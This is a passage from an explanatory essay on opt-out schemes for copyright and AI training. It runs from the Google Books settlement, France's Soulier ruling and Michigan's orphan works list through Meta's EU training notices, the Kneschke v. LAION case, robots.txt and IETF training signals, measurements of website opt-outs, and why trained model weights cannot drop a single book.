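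The people responsible for finding the owners also had reason not to look very hard. Chin observed that fewer opt-outs would leave more unclaimed books for Google to sell. The plaintiffs replied that locating owners was one of the registry's core missions, and the ASA did require "commercially reasonable efforts". But any company that treats silence as permission, including one training a model, gains when its notice fails to reach owners.

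Some owners who received the notice could not tell whether it applied to them. The ASA covered foreign books only if the owner had registered them with the US Copyright Office, or if they were published in Canada, Britain or Australia by January 2009. The office's online directory left out registrations from before 1978. Until shortly before the ruling, a German publisher who wanted to check an older title had to search the records in Washington in person or pay the office's staff $330 to search them.

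Chin also thought Congress should decide who looks after orphan works, and he worried that the ASA would give Google a monopoly over unclaimed books. Lawyers have disagreed about which objection decided the case. Grimmelmann concluded that the licence for future uses was the only problem Chin treated as enough by itself to reject the ASA. LLRX's *A Guide For the Perplexed Part IV* argued that the class's hostile reaction was the legal ground, and that the other objections mattered because so many members had raised them.

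The disagreement matters to anyone designing an opt-out because, on the second reading, a scheme that annoyed fewer people might have been approved. Grimmelmann's reading is closer to what Chin wrote, since a judge who finds that an agreement exceeds his powers cannot approve it, however popular it is.

Chin ended by urging the parties to turn the ASA into an opt-in settlement, which would meet many of the objections. Peters reports that Google had repeatedly rejected the idea because it would leave out too many works. LLRX pointed out that an opt-in settlement would have done little more than expand Google's existing arrangements with publishers, and could not have included unclaimed books. Grimmelmann expected the parties to return fairly quickly with a deal that did what Chin asked, but they did not, and the authors' case continued until the fair-use ruling of 2015.

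### France's six months to object

France wrote a similar scheme into law on 1 March 2012. It covered books published in France before 2001 that no publisher still sold. The national library listed these books in a free online database. Once a book had been listed for six months, a collecting society, which licenses works and collects fees for many owners, gained the right to license a digital edition.

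The society, Sofia, first had to offer the book's print publisher an exclusive ten-year licence. If the publisher declined, Sofia could license others for five years at a time. The author's share of the money had to be at least as large as the publisher's. An author who wanted to opt out had to write to the library within the six months.

The government ran a publicity campaign with an online mailing, flyers in the national press and banners on news websites. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Ruling of the Court of Justice in Soulier Revisited*, the authorities announced a new list of titles each spring, and authors were supposed to look themselves up in the register.

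In May 2013 two writers, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree that put the act into effect. The Conseil asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the EU's 2001 copyright directive allowed such a scheme, and in *Soulier and Doke* (2016) the court ruled that it did not.

The judges in *Soulier* accepted that an author's failure to object within a set period could amount to implied consent. Under the directive, nobody may copy a work or put it online without the author's prior consent unless one of the directive's exceptions applies, but that consent need not be explicit. In an earlier case, the court had held that a journalist who let a newspaper post his articles on an open website had in effect authorised everyone on the internet to read them there.

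For consent to be implied, the judges held, every author must "actually be informed" of the planned use and of how to stop it. Without that information the author cannot take a position, and any implied consent is "purely hypothetical". Nothing before the court showed that the French scheme had a mechanism for informing authors individually, so some might not have known that their books were on the list, and their silence did not show consent. The judges added that silence is especially weak evidence for books that left the market long ago, because nobody can presume that every author of a forgotten book wants it sold again.

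Chin considered whether the parties had made a proper effort to give notice, but the European judges required that the author actually know. By that standard, the million or so notices in the Google case would have supported an inference of consent only for owners who received and understood them.

The judges also objected to how authors could leave the French scheme. An author who wanted to withdraw a book later needed either the publisher's agreement or proof that nobody else held the rights. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars states from making the exercise of authors' rights depend on formalities. The court concluded that an author must be able to stop future use without anyone else's agreement and without first proving anything about other people's rights.

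The ruling changed less in France than its language suggests. In June 2017 the Conseil d'État annulled the parts of the decree on objection and withdrawal, but it left existing contracts in force and the register survived. Wolters Kluwer's commentary concludes that a duty to inform authors one by one would entail the high cost of finding them, which mass digitisation schemes exist to avoid.

The EU legislature then took another route in the 2019 directive that created the text and data mining exceptions. Articles 8 to 11 cover out-of-commerce works. A sufficiently representative collecting society may license libraries, museums and archives to put such works online for non-commercial purposes, and the licence can cover authors who never joined the society. Where no such society exists, an exception to copyright lets the institutions put the works on non-commercial websites.

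Owners can exclude their works at any time. The institutions must give notice at least six months before a work becomes available, through a single online portal run by the EU's Intellectual Property Office. Member states add further publicity where needed. Under the directive's preamble, publicity should be effective "without the need to inform each rightholder individually".

This drops the individual notice that the court had required three years earlier, but it does not contradict the court's ruling. In *Soulier*, the court ruled on when silence counts as consent, and noted that France could not create an exception that the EU legislature had not provided. The legislature provided one in 2019, so a library that uses the portal relies on the statute and does not need to claim that silent authors agreed.

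The legislature required less notice but, in return, limited who may use the works and for what purpose. Article 4 of the same directive lets companies mine texts without telling anyone and has no comparable limits.

### Michigan's list of orphans

In 2008 thirteen universities founded HathiTrust to pool the copies of scans that Google gave its partner libraries. Michigan's library announced in May 2011 that it would look for orphan works among the in-copyright books in this collection. In *Failure Is an Orphan* (2017), Robert Glushko recalls much optimism and strong support inside the university.

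Library staff chose out-of-print American books from 1923 to 1963 that were still in copyright and looked for the owners. If they found nobody, they added the title to a public list of candidates, which CBS News reported would stay online for 90 days. If no owner came forward in that time, the library would declare the book an orphan and let its users read it in full, with no more readers at once than it had printed copies. The library treated silence as evidence that nobody could find the owner, not as the owner's consent.

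The first 27 titles appeared in July. By September, when the Authors Guild was preparing to sue, additions from other universities had brought the list to 166. The Guild's *Found one! We re-unite an author with an "orphaned work"* describes what happened when its staff looked up a few of the names. A web search for J. R. Salamanca, whose first novel had become an Elvis Presley film, brought up a magazine interview that mentioned his literary agent, and the agent's number was in an online phone directory. The staff reached the agent's wife in about two and a half minutes. Salamanca was alive, an emeritus professor living in Maryland, and had signed an e-book contract for another novel that month. Neither his agent nor his son had heard of the list.

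Other people joined the search once the Guild publicised the list. According to the Authors Guild's *University of Michigan suspends HathiTrust Orphan Works Project*, within days they had found owners, or leads to owners, for 50 of the 163 books then listed. Four of the authors were alive and two of the books were in print. The Guild was suing the university and had an incentive to count generously, but Michigan admitted to errors, "some of them serious", and suspended the project within a week of the lawsuit. Finding these owners took only web searches, standard copyright databases and phone calls, as Grimmelmann noted in The Laboratorium's *HathiTrust Single-Handedly Sinks Orphan Works Reform* (2011).

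Michigan's librarians defended the design, saying that the list had always been meant to find owners and had now done so before the library made any pages available. Paul Courant, the university librarian, told The University Record that the Guild's publicity had had a good effect. He has a point, since the library had built in a delay so that people could find mistakes, and they did. Google's 2005 window had no equivalent stage for catching mistakes.

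Still, the owners came to light because of the Guild's phone calls and blog posts. Until then, the list was on library websites that a retired novelist had no reason to visit. The waiting period worked because an organisation with members, contacts and a grievance went through the titles one by one, which was feasible with 163 books. Nobody could do the same in 90 days for the millions of books Anthropic downloaded. The courts never ruled on the method. In *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit declined to decide whether the project was lawful, because the university had distributed nothing and might never revive it.

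### Meta's notices to European users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has come closest to repeating Google's window for AI training. In 2024 it told European users that it would train its models on their posts, photos and captions from 26 June, and that they could object. Meta said it had sent more than two billion in-app notifications and emails from 22 May onwards, according to Data Phoenix's *Meta expressed its disappointment at having to pause training*. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, arguing that Meta should ask users first. Meta paused the plan that June after the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, raised concerns.

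The dispute was about personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not copyright, because users license their posts to Meta when they accept its terms of service. Consent under that law requires a clear affirmative act, so silence does not count. Meta relied instead on a provision that lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's own interests do not outweigh. People then have a right to object. Notice and an easy objection form count in the company's favour when those interests are weighed, rather as the "no-archive" tag helped Google in *Field*.

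Meta tried again in April 2025, with training due to start on 27 May. In its *DPC statement on Meta AI*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission credits Meta with notifying all users in both 2024 and 2025, simplifying the objection form and lengthening the notice period. Users had about six weeks to object, roughly half as long as Google gave publishers in 2005. Meta also agreed to honour the objections it had received in 2024.

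A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked a court in Cologne to stop the training. The judges refused on 23 May, four days before it began. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), they found that an average user could easily object and that six weeks was long enough to make an informed decision. The Norwegian consumer council, Forbrukerrådet, argued in its *Letter to Meta Ireland and Facebook Norway* (2025) that a deadline restricts the right to object, because the GDPR lets people object at any time. Users could still object after 27 May, but the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner warned that a late objection would not affect training that had already used the person's data.

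Meta's notice appeared better than any author of an out-of-print book has had. Meta had a working way to contact each user and used it in two successive years, amid heavy press coverage. noyb then commissioned the Gallup Institute to ask 1,000 Meta users in Germany what they knew and wanted, and published the results in August 2025.

| Meta users in Germany, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Had heard of the training plan | 73% |
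| Had not heard of it | 27% |
| Instagram users who remembered the in-app notice | 40% |
| Facebook users who remembered the email | 39% |
| People aged 16 to 30 who remembered Meta telling them | 21% |
| People over 60 who remembered Meta telling them | 48% |
| Wanted Meta to use their data for AI training | 7% |
| Did not want it to | 66% |

The overall figures come from noyb (2025) and MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025). Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy* breaks down who remembered the notices. noyb campaigns against Meta, and people forget emails they have read, so the share who received a notice was surely higher than the share who remembered one. But the gap between 73% and 40% suggests that many users learned of the plan from the news or from friends. noyb's estimate of 68.5 million unaware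 people across Europe is rough, because it applies German answers to everyone and equals 25%, not 27%, of the 274 million users noyb assumed.

The survey measured awareness and wishes, not objections, but it still helps in judging what silence meant. Two-thirds of the users did not want their posts in the training data, so unless about two-thirds objected, many who stayed silent were against it. An Icelandic government page, Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence*, told the public that the processing would be "deemed approved" if no objection arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the survey. The number of objections would show how much silence differed from approval. The Irish regulator required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working (Euronews, 2025), and that report would be the natural place to include the number.

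These numbers cast some doubt on Chin's confidence that hardly anyone could have missed the news about Google Books. Professional authors may follow publishing disputes more closely than Instagram users follow privacy policies. But the book mailing had no equivalent of a login screen, and it was meant to reach heirs as well as working writers.

### A test for adequate notice

Anyone who wants to rely on silence, or is judging a company that does, can ask five questions about the notice.

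1. Did the owners actually learn of the plan? Counting the messages sent does not answer this. A survey of a sample of owners before the deadline would, and it would cost little next to a training run.
2. Could each owner tell whether their own work was included, and what the company would do with it? A publisher who must pay for a search of old registrations to find out has not had adequate notice.
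3. Did the company look for the owners before it waited for them, and did someone with no interest in their silence check the search?
4. Could an owner refuse alone, without a publisher's agreement or proof of other people's rights?
5. Did silence permit only the use that the notice described? The wider and longer the permission, the less a single announcement can support it.

The first of these is the hardest for AI developers. Meta could write to its users because they had accounts. A developer that trains on scraped web pages or scanned books has no address for most of the writers, and an announcement on its own website would reach about as many of them as Michigan's list did. The developer can still publish the announcement and honour any objections, but it then needs a legal ground other than consent, such as fair use or Article 4, for using everyone else's work.

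## Identifying the works and recording objections

An owner who wants to refuse has to tell the company which texts the refusal covers, and the company needs some reason to believe that the person refusing has the right to do so. In 2005 Google left it to owners to identify their works. Its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, wrote in the Wall Street Journal, "Copyright-holders are free to send us a list of titles" (quoted in Out-Law, 2005).

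The AAP had proposed that Google use ISBNs to identify books in copyright and get permission from their publishers and authors before scanning. Google refused. Patricia Schroeder, the AAP's president, said that a company able to scan every book in English could "surely" use ISBNs, and that the refusal had left her members no choice but to sue.

Both procedures depended on matching a library book with someone who held rights in it. Under the AAP's plan, Google would have had to find the publisher, and would not have scanned the book if it couldn't. Under Google's plan, rights holders had to list their books, and Google scanned any book that was unlisted or listed incorrectly.

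### What an ISBN identifies

An ISBN identifies one edition of a book, in one format, from one publisher. The British book trade introduced such numbers in 1967, and they became an international standard in 1970. The opening digits identify the publisher. Books from the University of British Columbia Press (UBC Press), for example, begin with 0 for the English-language group and 7748 for the press. A computer can therefore sort a modern library catalogue by publisher quickly. For recent books from large houses such as the five that sued Google, the AAP's plan would probably have worked well.

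ISBNs would have worked much less well for the books Google meant to scan first, which were mostly older and out of circulation. A novel from 1950 has no ISBN unless somebody reissued it later. An ISBN leads to the publisher of that edition, who may no longer control the rights. Many contracts return them to the author once a book goes out of print, but the number on the old copies stays the same. For an orphan work, the number may lead to a firm that closed decades ago. Google could have used ISBNs to find out whom to ask about the easier books, but it would have needed another rule for the rest.

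### A small publisher makes its list

On 27 October 2005, five days before Google resumed scanning, UBC Press's director, Peter Milroy, wrote to Google. He listed 435 titles that the press had put into the Publisher Program or was about to, and told Google to keep these, and every other book with the press's ISBN prefix, out of the Library Project. Newman (2010), who assembled the press's claim under the later class settlement, describes the objection in *The Google Book Settlement*.

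Newman could not establish whether Google had followed the instruction. In autumn 2009 the settlement database showed that Google had scanned 491 of the press's 916 works without authorisation, but by January 2010 the figure was 379. The settlement's administrator said Google had corrected entries for books it had scheduled but never scanned, and the press could not check this. Google's page for one title, *Killer Whales*, recorded that Google had scanned two editions from the University of California's copies on 7 August 2009. If those copies carried the press's prefix, the 2005 instruction had failed. By the time of the settlement, Google was promising to honour opt-out requests only if owners specified each book individually, so a prefix would no longer have been enough.

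To exclude books under the settlement, owners first had to claim them in a searchable database. The press therefore needed a list of everything it had published, but no single source covered all its titles since 1971. Newman merged two internal databases and a distributor's records into a spreadsheet. She checked it against the paper register where the press had recorded its ISBNs until the mid-2000s, and against the press's shelf of nearly every book it had produced.

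The shelf copies explained some puzzles about ISBNs. The press had put the same ISBN on the hardback and the softcover of a book on Pacific salmon, after re-covering damaged stock. It had printed the wrong number in two other books and pasted in corrections, and Google listed those books under both numbers. Google's database also left out three of the press's titles and listed about a hundred more under only the hardback or only the softcover number. A search for the press's prefix missed about a third of its hardback and paperback numbers from before 2009. Searches for the press's name found some of the missing books, along with many from other publishers.

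A publisher could also upload a list of its books, and the software would look for matches. It tried the ISBN or the Library of Congress number first. Without one of those, the title, author and publisher's name all had to agree with Google's entry. A publisher that wrote "University of BC Press" where Google had "UBC Press" got the message "unidentifiable". Owners could not correct Google's bibliographic errors themselves.

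The press also had to determine whether it still held the rights. Most of its older contracts did not mention electronic rights, some titles belonged to co-publishers, and a few contracts let rights return to the author after a set time. Publishers had to state how confident they were that the rights had not reverted. If an author and a publisher both had an interest in a book still in print, Google had to follow the more restrictive instruction. That is a sensible rule for any opt-out, because it prevents one party's silence or consent from overriding the other's objection.

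The publisher that did all this was organised and had staff, records and a copy of almost every book. An author with one novel would have had an easier search, and after complaints the administrator also accepted plain lists of titles. But the 82-day window in 2005 gave a publisher with hundreds of titles little time for this kind of work, and the 27 days that some publishers had after Google's reminder letter gave them almost none.

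### Objecting at a website and objecting to a work

A website owner can object by writing a rule in the site's robots.txt file or by setting the server to send a header with each page. Either method covers whatever text is at that address, but not copies elsewhere. Nobody needs to identify a work or prove a right in it. A list of titles, like the ones Google accepted in 2005, applies to works wherever the copies are, as would a public register of objections. A note in an e-book's metadata, the descriptive data inside the file, moves with that file but does not affect other copies of the book.

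A register works only if developers compare their texts with its entries. They could compare ISBNs where texts have them, or compute a fingerprint from the text itself. One such fingerprint is the International Standard Content Code, which the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2024. Near-identical files receive similar codes even if their names or identifying numbers differ.

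Suppose a novel came out in hardback in 1965, in paperback in 1988 and as an e-book in 2015. The publisher's website offers the first chapter and blocks AI crawlers. A reader has typed long passages into a blog, and a pirate site hosts the e-book with its metadata removed. The table shows which copies each kind of objection covers, assuming the developer looks for objections and respects them.

| Copy of the novel | Publisher's robots.txt | Note in the e-book's metadata | Register of ISBNs | Register of fingerprints |
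|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chapter on the publisher's site | Yes | No | Only if the page gives the ISBN | Perhaps, as it is only an extract |
| 1965 hardback, scanned from a library | No | No | No, it has none | Yes, if the scan is clean |
| 1988 paperback, bought and scanned | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| E-book bought from a shop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E-book on the pirate site | No | No | Only if the ISBN is still in the text | Yes |
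| Passages on the reader's blog | No | No | No | Perhaps |

The publisher has blocked every crawler it can, but this protects only one chapter. The author controls none of these sites and cannot protect even that chapter without the publisher's help. European law fills one gap, since its text and data mining exception does not cover the pirate copy. The library hardback is the case Google faced in 2005, when a list of titles sent to the company could keep printed books from being scanned, which no file on a server could do.

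Fingerprints cover the most copies, but they also require the most work from other people. Someone has to run the register and check that the people who add entries have the rights they claim, or a rival could block a book by falsely claiming it. Each developer has to check its whole collection against the entries, which it can do only after copying the texts. Robots.txt avoids all of this work. A crawler reads one small file at a fixed address before it fetches anything else, which helps to explain why companies prefer robots.txt.

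### Whether a plain sentence counts

In the EU, an owner's reservation takes away a company's right to mine a text under Article 4(3), so the form of the reservation matters a great deal. The leading case is Kneschke v. LAION. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, had licensed a picture to a photo agency, which put a watermarked copy on its website. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the agency's site prohibited automated downloading. LAION, a German non-profit, downloaded the picture anyway while building a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI, and Kneschke sued.

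German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable, and the agency had written its prohibition in ordinary prose. The regional court in Hamburg ruled for LAION in September 2024, but remarked in passing that a sentence in natural language might be machine-readable. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, reports that the legal scholar João Pedro Quintais considers this reading contrary to recital 18 of the directive. The recital requires machine-readable means for online content, but it also gives a website's terms and conditions as an example of such means, so both sides can rely on it.

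Kneschke lost again in the higher regional court on 10 December 2025. As CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains, the judges relied on both the general mining exception and the one for research, and found no effective reservation. heise online's *AI Training* reports that the plain-language prohibition was not sufficient. The judges did accept, in owners' favour, that the machine-readability requirement is open to any technology and that the agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's because the agency was his licensee. A photographer or novelist can thus benefit from an objection that somebody else makes on a site the artist doesn't run, if it takes a form the law accepts.

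The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that the court will rule on 17 December. The court could decide for LAION on the research exception alone, without settling what form an objection must take.

Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU Court of Justice, has given an opinion in Like Company v. Google, the Hungarian publisher's case. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he discussed them anyway. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), an account of the opinion by the German AI news site KIberblick, he accepts robots.txt and Google's own Google-Extended tag as valid reservations, and terms of use can suffice if current crawlers reliably understand them.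 The court often follows its Advocates General but does not have to, and it has set no date for judgment.

Under Szpunar's test, the answer depends on the technology available when the copying took place. A sentence that crawlers could not interpret a few years ago may be easy for them now. Owners can fairly say that a company selling a model that summarises contracts should be able to understand "no data mining". Developers can answer that a crawler visits millions of sites, that the terms are in many languages and on pages with no fixed address, and that they have to guess what an ambiguous clause means. The disagreement affects few sites so far. Lawenda estimates that between 0.005% and 0.092% of the sites in five EU countries have an opt-out in their terms of service. In Germany, counting the sites that object only in their terms would add about 5% to the number of opt-outs.

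Jurisdictions also differ on whether robots.txt is a sufficient objection. A court in Amsterdam ruled that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient, while the Budapest Court of Appeal, in a dispute over search indexing, treated robots.txt as a machine-readable objection. Poland requires a machine-readable format together with metadata, while Slovakia requires no particular form. The European Commission began consulting in December 2025 on which technical protocols AI companies should recognise, but had published no list by October 2026. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for reservations made by other appropriate means, so an official list would not necessarily be complete.

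### From one list to many signals

A publisher that objected in 2005 wrote to one company about one project. Website owners can now choose among several signals, and each developer decides which ones to honour. In robots.txt, an owner usually has to refuse crawlers by name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI, ClaudeBot for Anthropic and CCBot for Common Crawl. An owner who blocks only GPTBot has not objected to Google's crawling. In Lawenda's data, between 20% and 42% of the sites that object by naming crawlers, depending on the country, name only one operator's crawlers.

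The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences to fix this. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) is a draft of the terms, and *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) shows how a site would attach them to its pages. The owner would refuse AI training by adding the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` to robots.txt or having the server send it as a header. The group aimed to finish the vocabulary by August 2026 but was still working in November.

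On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a rival design, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. The site owner writes `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training` in robots.txt where a crawler's name would normally go, followed by the usual Disallow and Allow lines, so the file needs no new kind of line. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that Google's software drops robots.txt lines it does not recognise but can already read groups in this format. An owner could refuse training on the whole site and still allow it for the press kit.

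Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, and Sasson set out the companies' plans.

| Company | Plan for the shared signal | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Adding support now | Support across all its services will take time |
| OpenAI | In the coming months | Existing crawler rules stay in force |
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | NoArchive and NoCache tags stop counting as objections on 1 March 2027 |
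| Google | Early 2027 | Treats the signal as a block on Google-Extended |
| Meta | No commitment | |

This would bring back some of the simplicity of 2005 for website owners. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* presents the signal as a way to give several providers the same answer at once, rather than keeping separate rules for each as before.

Publishers' representatives have objected to the default and to how the companies went about it. Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a publishers' coalition on standards, said that jointly backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. He also reads the draft as permitting training unless a publisher opts out. Kelley's design does not go quite that far, because a file without the new group contains no preference either way. But a company that believes it needs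 no permission will treat the absence of a preference as freedom to train, so in practice Springer is right about the United States. As Sasson points out, existing rules do not carry over. Even a rule addressed to all crawlers does not express the new preference, so no website had expressed one when the signal appeared.

In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) writes that the announcements and much of the press coverage left out the standards work already under way at the IETF. Paul Bannister of Raptive called the signal "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to avoid text from third-party scrapers or from archives such as Common Crawl. He still saw some use in it, as "one other arrow" among the many things a publisher must do.

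Microsoft's change shows that an objection can expire without its owner doing anything. Site owners have been able to refuse AI training by Microsoft with the NoArchive tag, which is related to the tag that Blake Field left off his pages before suing Google, but from 1 March 2027 it will no longer count. Once Microsoft detects one of its new preferences anywhere on a site, it will also ignore the old tags on every other page there. An owner who tests the new system on a few pages therefore removes the protection from the rest. A publisher that sent Google its list in 2005 could keep a copy as a record of its request, but a site owner today has to follow each company's documentation to know whether an old objection still stands.

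### Who writes the signal

Most website owners did not write their site's robots.txt file. The platform that hosts an online shop usually generates the file, and a hosting company or the software that runs a site may also do so. Lawenda, of the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center in Poland, set out to measure whose decisions the opt-outs in these files represent. Lawenda calls an opt-out that a platform sets on its users' behalf "delegated consent".

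In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every domain that Common Crawl had recorded in the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German parts of the web, and found 3,445,751 reachable sites. For each site, the crawler collected robots.txt, the home page's headers and tags, and three other files in which owners can state preferences about mining or AI. Lawenda counted a site as opting out if it blocked a known AI crawler from the whole site, used a recognised no-training signal, or stated an objection in words in one of the files.

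To find out who had set the opt-out, Lawenda compared the files with the templates that platforms use and looked for byte-identical files on more than one site. Identical files suggest that the owners copied a list or used the same software. As a check, a language model labelled 300 sites without access to the results, and its labels matched the classification on 299.

Only 45,837 sites, or 1.33%, opted out. The share ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, and most of the gap came from one company. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, writes a line into its customers' robots.txt files that allows search but not AI training. Archived copies show the line appearing on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026. Lawenda opened a trial shop in November and found the opt-out already selected in the settings. About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carried the line.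 Without that line, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%.

| How the opt-out came about | Result |
|---|---|
| Platform refuses unless the owner changes the setting (Shoptet, IdoSell) | 60% to 95% of the platform's sites opt out |
| Owner must switch the refusal on (Cloudflare, Squarespace) | At most 2.1% of sites opt out |
| Share of all opt-outs that platforms or hosts set by default, Czech Republic | 78% |
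| The same share, Slovakia | 71% |
| The same share, Poland, Hungary and Germany | 15% to 20% |

Platforms that refuse by default produce many times more opt-outs than platforms that offer a switch, but the difference is weak evidence of how many owners want to refuse. Shoptet's customers may be glad of the setting or may never have seen it, and Lawenda did not ask them. In 2005 it was unclear what owners meant by their silence, and now it is also unclear what their refusals mean. A developer could argue that a shop platform's default is not the express reservation that EU law requires, a point Lawenda considers legally open. The Hamburg court's treatment of Kneschke's agency gives owners some support, but that agency held a licence for the picture, and a company that hosts a shop usually has no such contract for the text.

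The figures count websites rather than works or words, so a small garden furniture shop counts as much as a newspaper. They therefore cannot show how much of the text that developers want is off limits. They also miss blocking that a company such as Cloudflare does in its network, because it does not appear in a site's files.

Lawenda also found that Common Crawl data undercounts opt-outs. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely appear in its records. Lawenda drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry's public list of all 493,505. Among the reachable sites in the sample, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the list from Common Crawl, which had missed about a third of the opt-outs. A developer that looked for objections only in a Common Crawl archive would therefore miss some, although the archive would also hold little or no text from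 the sites that had blocked the crawler.

### Whether crawlers obey

A rule in robots.txt works only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow it. Lawenda cites a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues titled *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. Abu-Fadel reports more recent data from ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI crawlers on more than 50 publishers' properties. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests there in 30 days, and 0.15% of those were for robots.txt.

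The 0.15% figure does not show that the crawlers ignored the rules, because a crawler can read robots.txt once and then fetch thousands of pages in accordance with it. At that rate, a billion requests would include 1.5 million readings of robots.txt, or up to a thousand a day for each property. To measure compliance, ScalePost would have to count how often crawlers fetched pages that robots.txt disallowed.

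Site owners who block a crawler by name can make that count from their server logs, provided that the crawler identifies itself accurately. They cannot do this with the shared signal, because it covers how companies may use a page, not whether they may fetch it. A training crawler that complies with the signal still requests the page, so its visit looks the same in the logs as one from a company that ignores the signal. Owners who want to keep crawlers out altogether still need rules for each crawler, or network-level blocking, which does not depend on the crawler's compliance.

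KIberblick reports that Szpunar points to the AI Act as a way for owners to check compliance. The Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A newspaper might learn from such a summary whether a company had used its website. A novelist, whose book could have come from a library, a shop or a stranger's blog, would need to know which works the company had used, and from which copies.

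## Stopping before copying, and withdrawing afterwards

Many authors will learn only afterwards that a company has used their book. The effect of a late objection depends on what the company has made from the book. Google indexed each book separately, so it could remove one from its service years after scanning it. AI training blends all the texts into one set of weights, no part of which belongs to a single book, so a developer has no comparable way to remove one from a finished model.

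### From the shelf to the snippet

According to the Second Circuit, Google scanned library books, used software to turn the images into machine-readable text, and built an index from that text. The index covered millions of volumes and listed, under each word, the books that contained it. A search for "marsh" returned a list of the books containing that word and, for most of them, a few snippets from the scanned pages.

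Every entry in such an index points to a particular book. To withdraw a book, Google can delete the entries that point to it, along with the text and the page images. A search for "marsh" then returns one book fewer, and the other results stay the same. Google could also correct the phrase counts in its ngrams tool by subtracting the withdrawn book's share.

The rejected class settlement, as Chin described it, would have required full withdrawal within 30 days. The online form that Google offered only removed a book from snippet view. The Second Circuit noted that Google keeps the original page images, partly to extract the text again when recognition software improves. On that description, an owner who used the form stopped people from seeing the text, but Google still had the book and could use it in new ways.

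Google could not remove the copies held by its partner libraries, which by 2015 had downloaded at least 2.7 million digital copies of their own volumes. Its August 2005 offer not to scan listed books was therefore stronger than any later removal, because a book that Google never scanned had no digital copies to remove.

### From the file to the weights

To train a model, a developer first crawls websites, buys or downloads books, and reuses datasets that others have assembled. It then filters out duplicates, spam and other unwanted text. Software splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each distinct token a number. The first Harry Potter novel has about 77,000 words, or slightly more than 100,000 tokens.

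The developer then feeds the tokens to the model in batches. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program measures how far these predictions were from the token that actually follows. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that would have reduced the error:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on this batch

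The gradient measures how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. The program repeats this for every batch until the run ends. The developer usually trains the model further to follow instructions, then releases it as a service on its own computers or as a file of weights that anyone can download.

A trained model runs without its training files. Deleting one author's file after training, or even all of the files, therefore does not change how the model works.

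A toy example shows why the developer cannot simply subtract the book afterwards. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each text moves it halfway towards the text's own value. Three texts have the values 8, 4 and 6. The first moves the weight to 4, the second leaves it there, and the third moves it to 5. The first text's author then objects. Without that text, the weight would have gone from 0 to 2 and then to 4. Subtracting the 4 that the first text added gives 1 instead, because that text changed the starting point of every later step. The sure way to get the right weight is to redo those steps without it.

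That takes a few seconds with three texts. Llama 3.1 70B, published by Meta in 2024, has 70 billion weights, and each training step depended on all the steps before it. The table compares what an objection can still achieve in each case, depending on when it arrives.

| When the objection arrives | Google's index | A trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | Google never scans the book | The developer never collects the text |
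| After copying, before processing | Google can delete the scan | The developer can delete the text, if it can find every copy |
| During processing | Google can delete whatever it has made so far | The developer can drop the text from the rest of the run, but earlier weight updates remain |
| After processing | Google can delete the book's entries and leave the others alone | Deleting the text leaves the weights unchanged |
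| After release | Google can stop showing snippets, but libraries keep their copies | The developer can filter its own service, but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded |

Published weights spread much further than the libraries' scans did. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports 105,029 downloads of Llama 3.1 70B from one website in May 2025 alone, well after the model's popularity had peaked.

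### How much of a book the weights can hold

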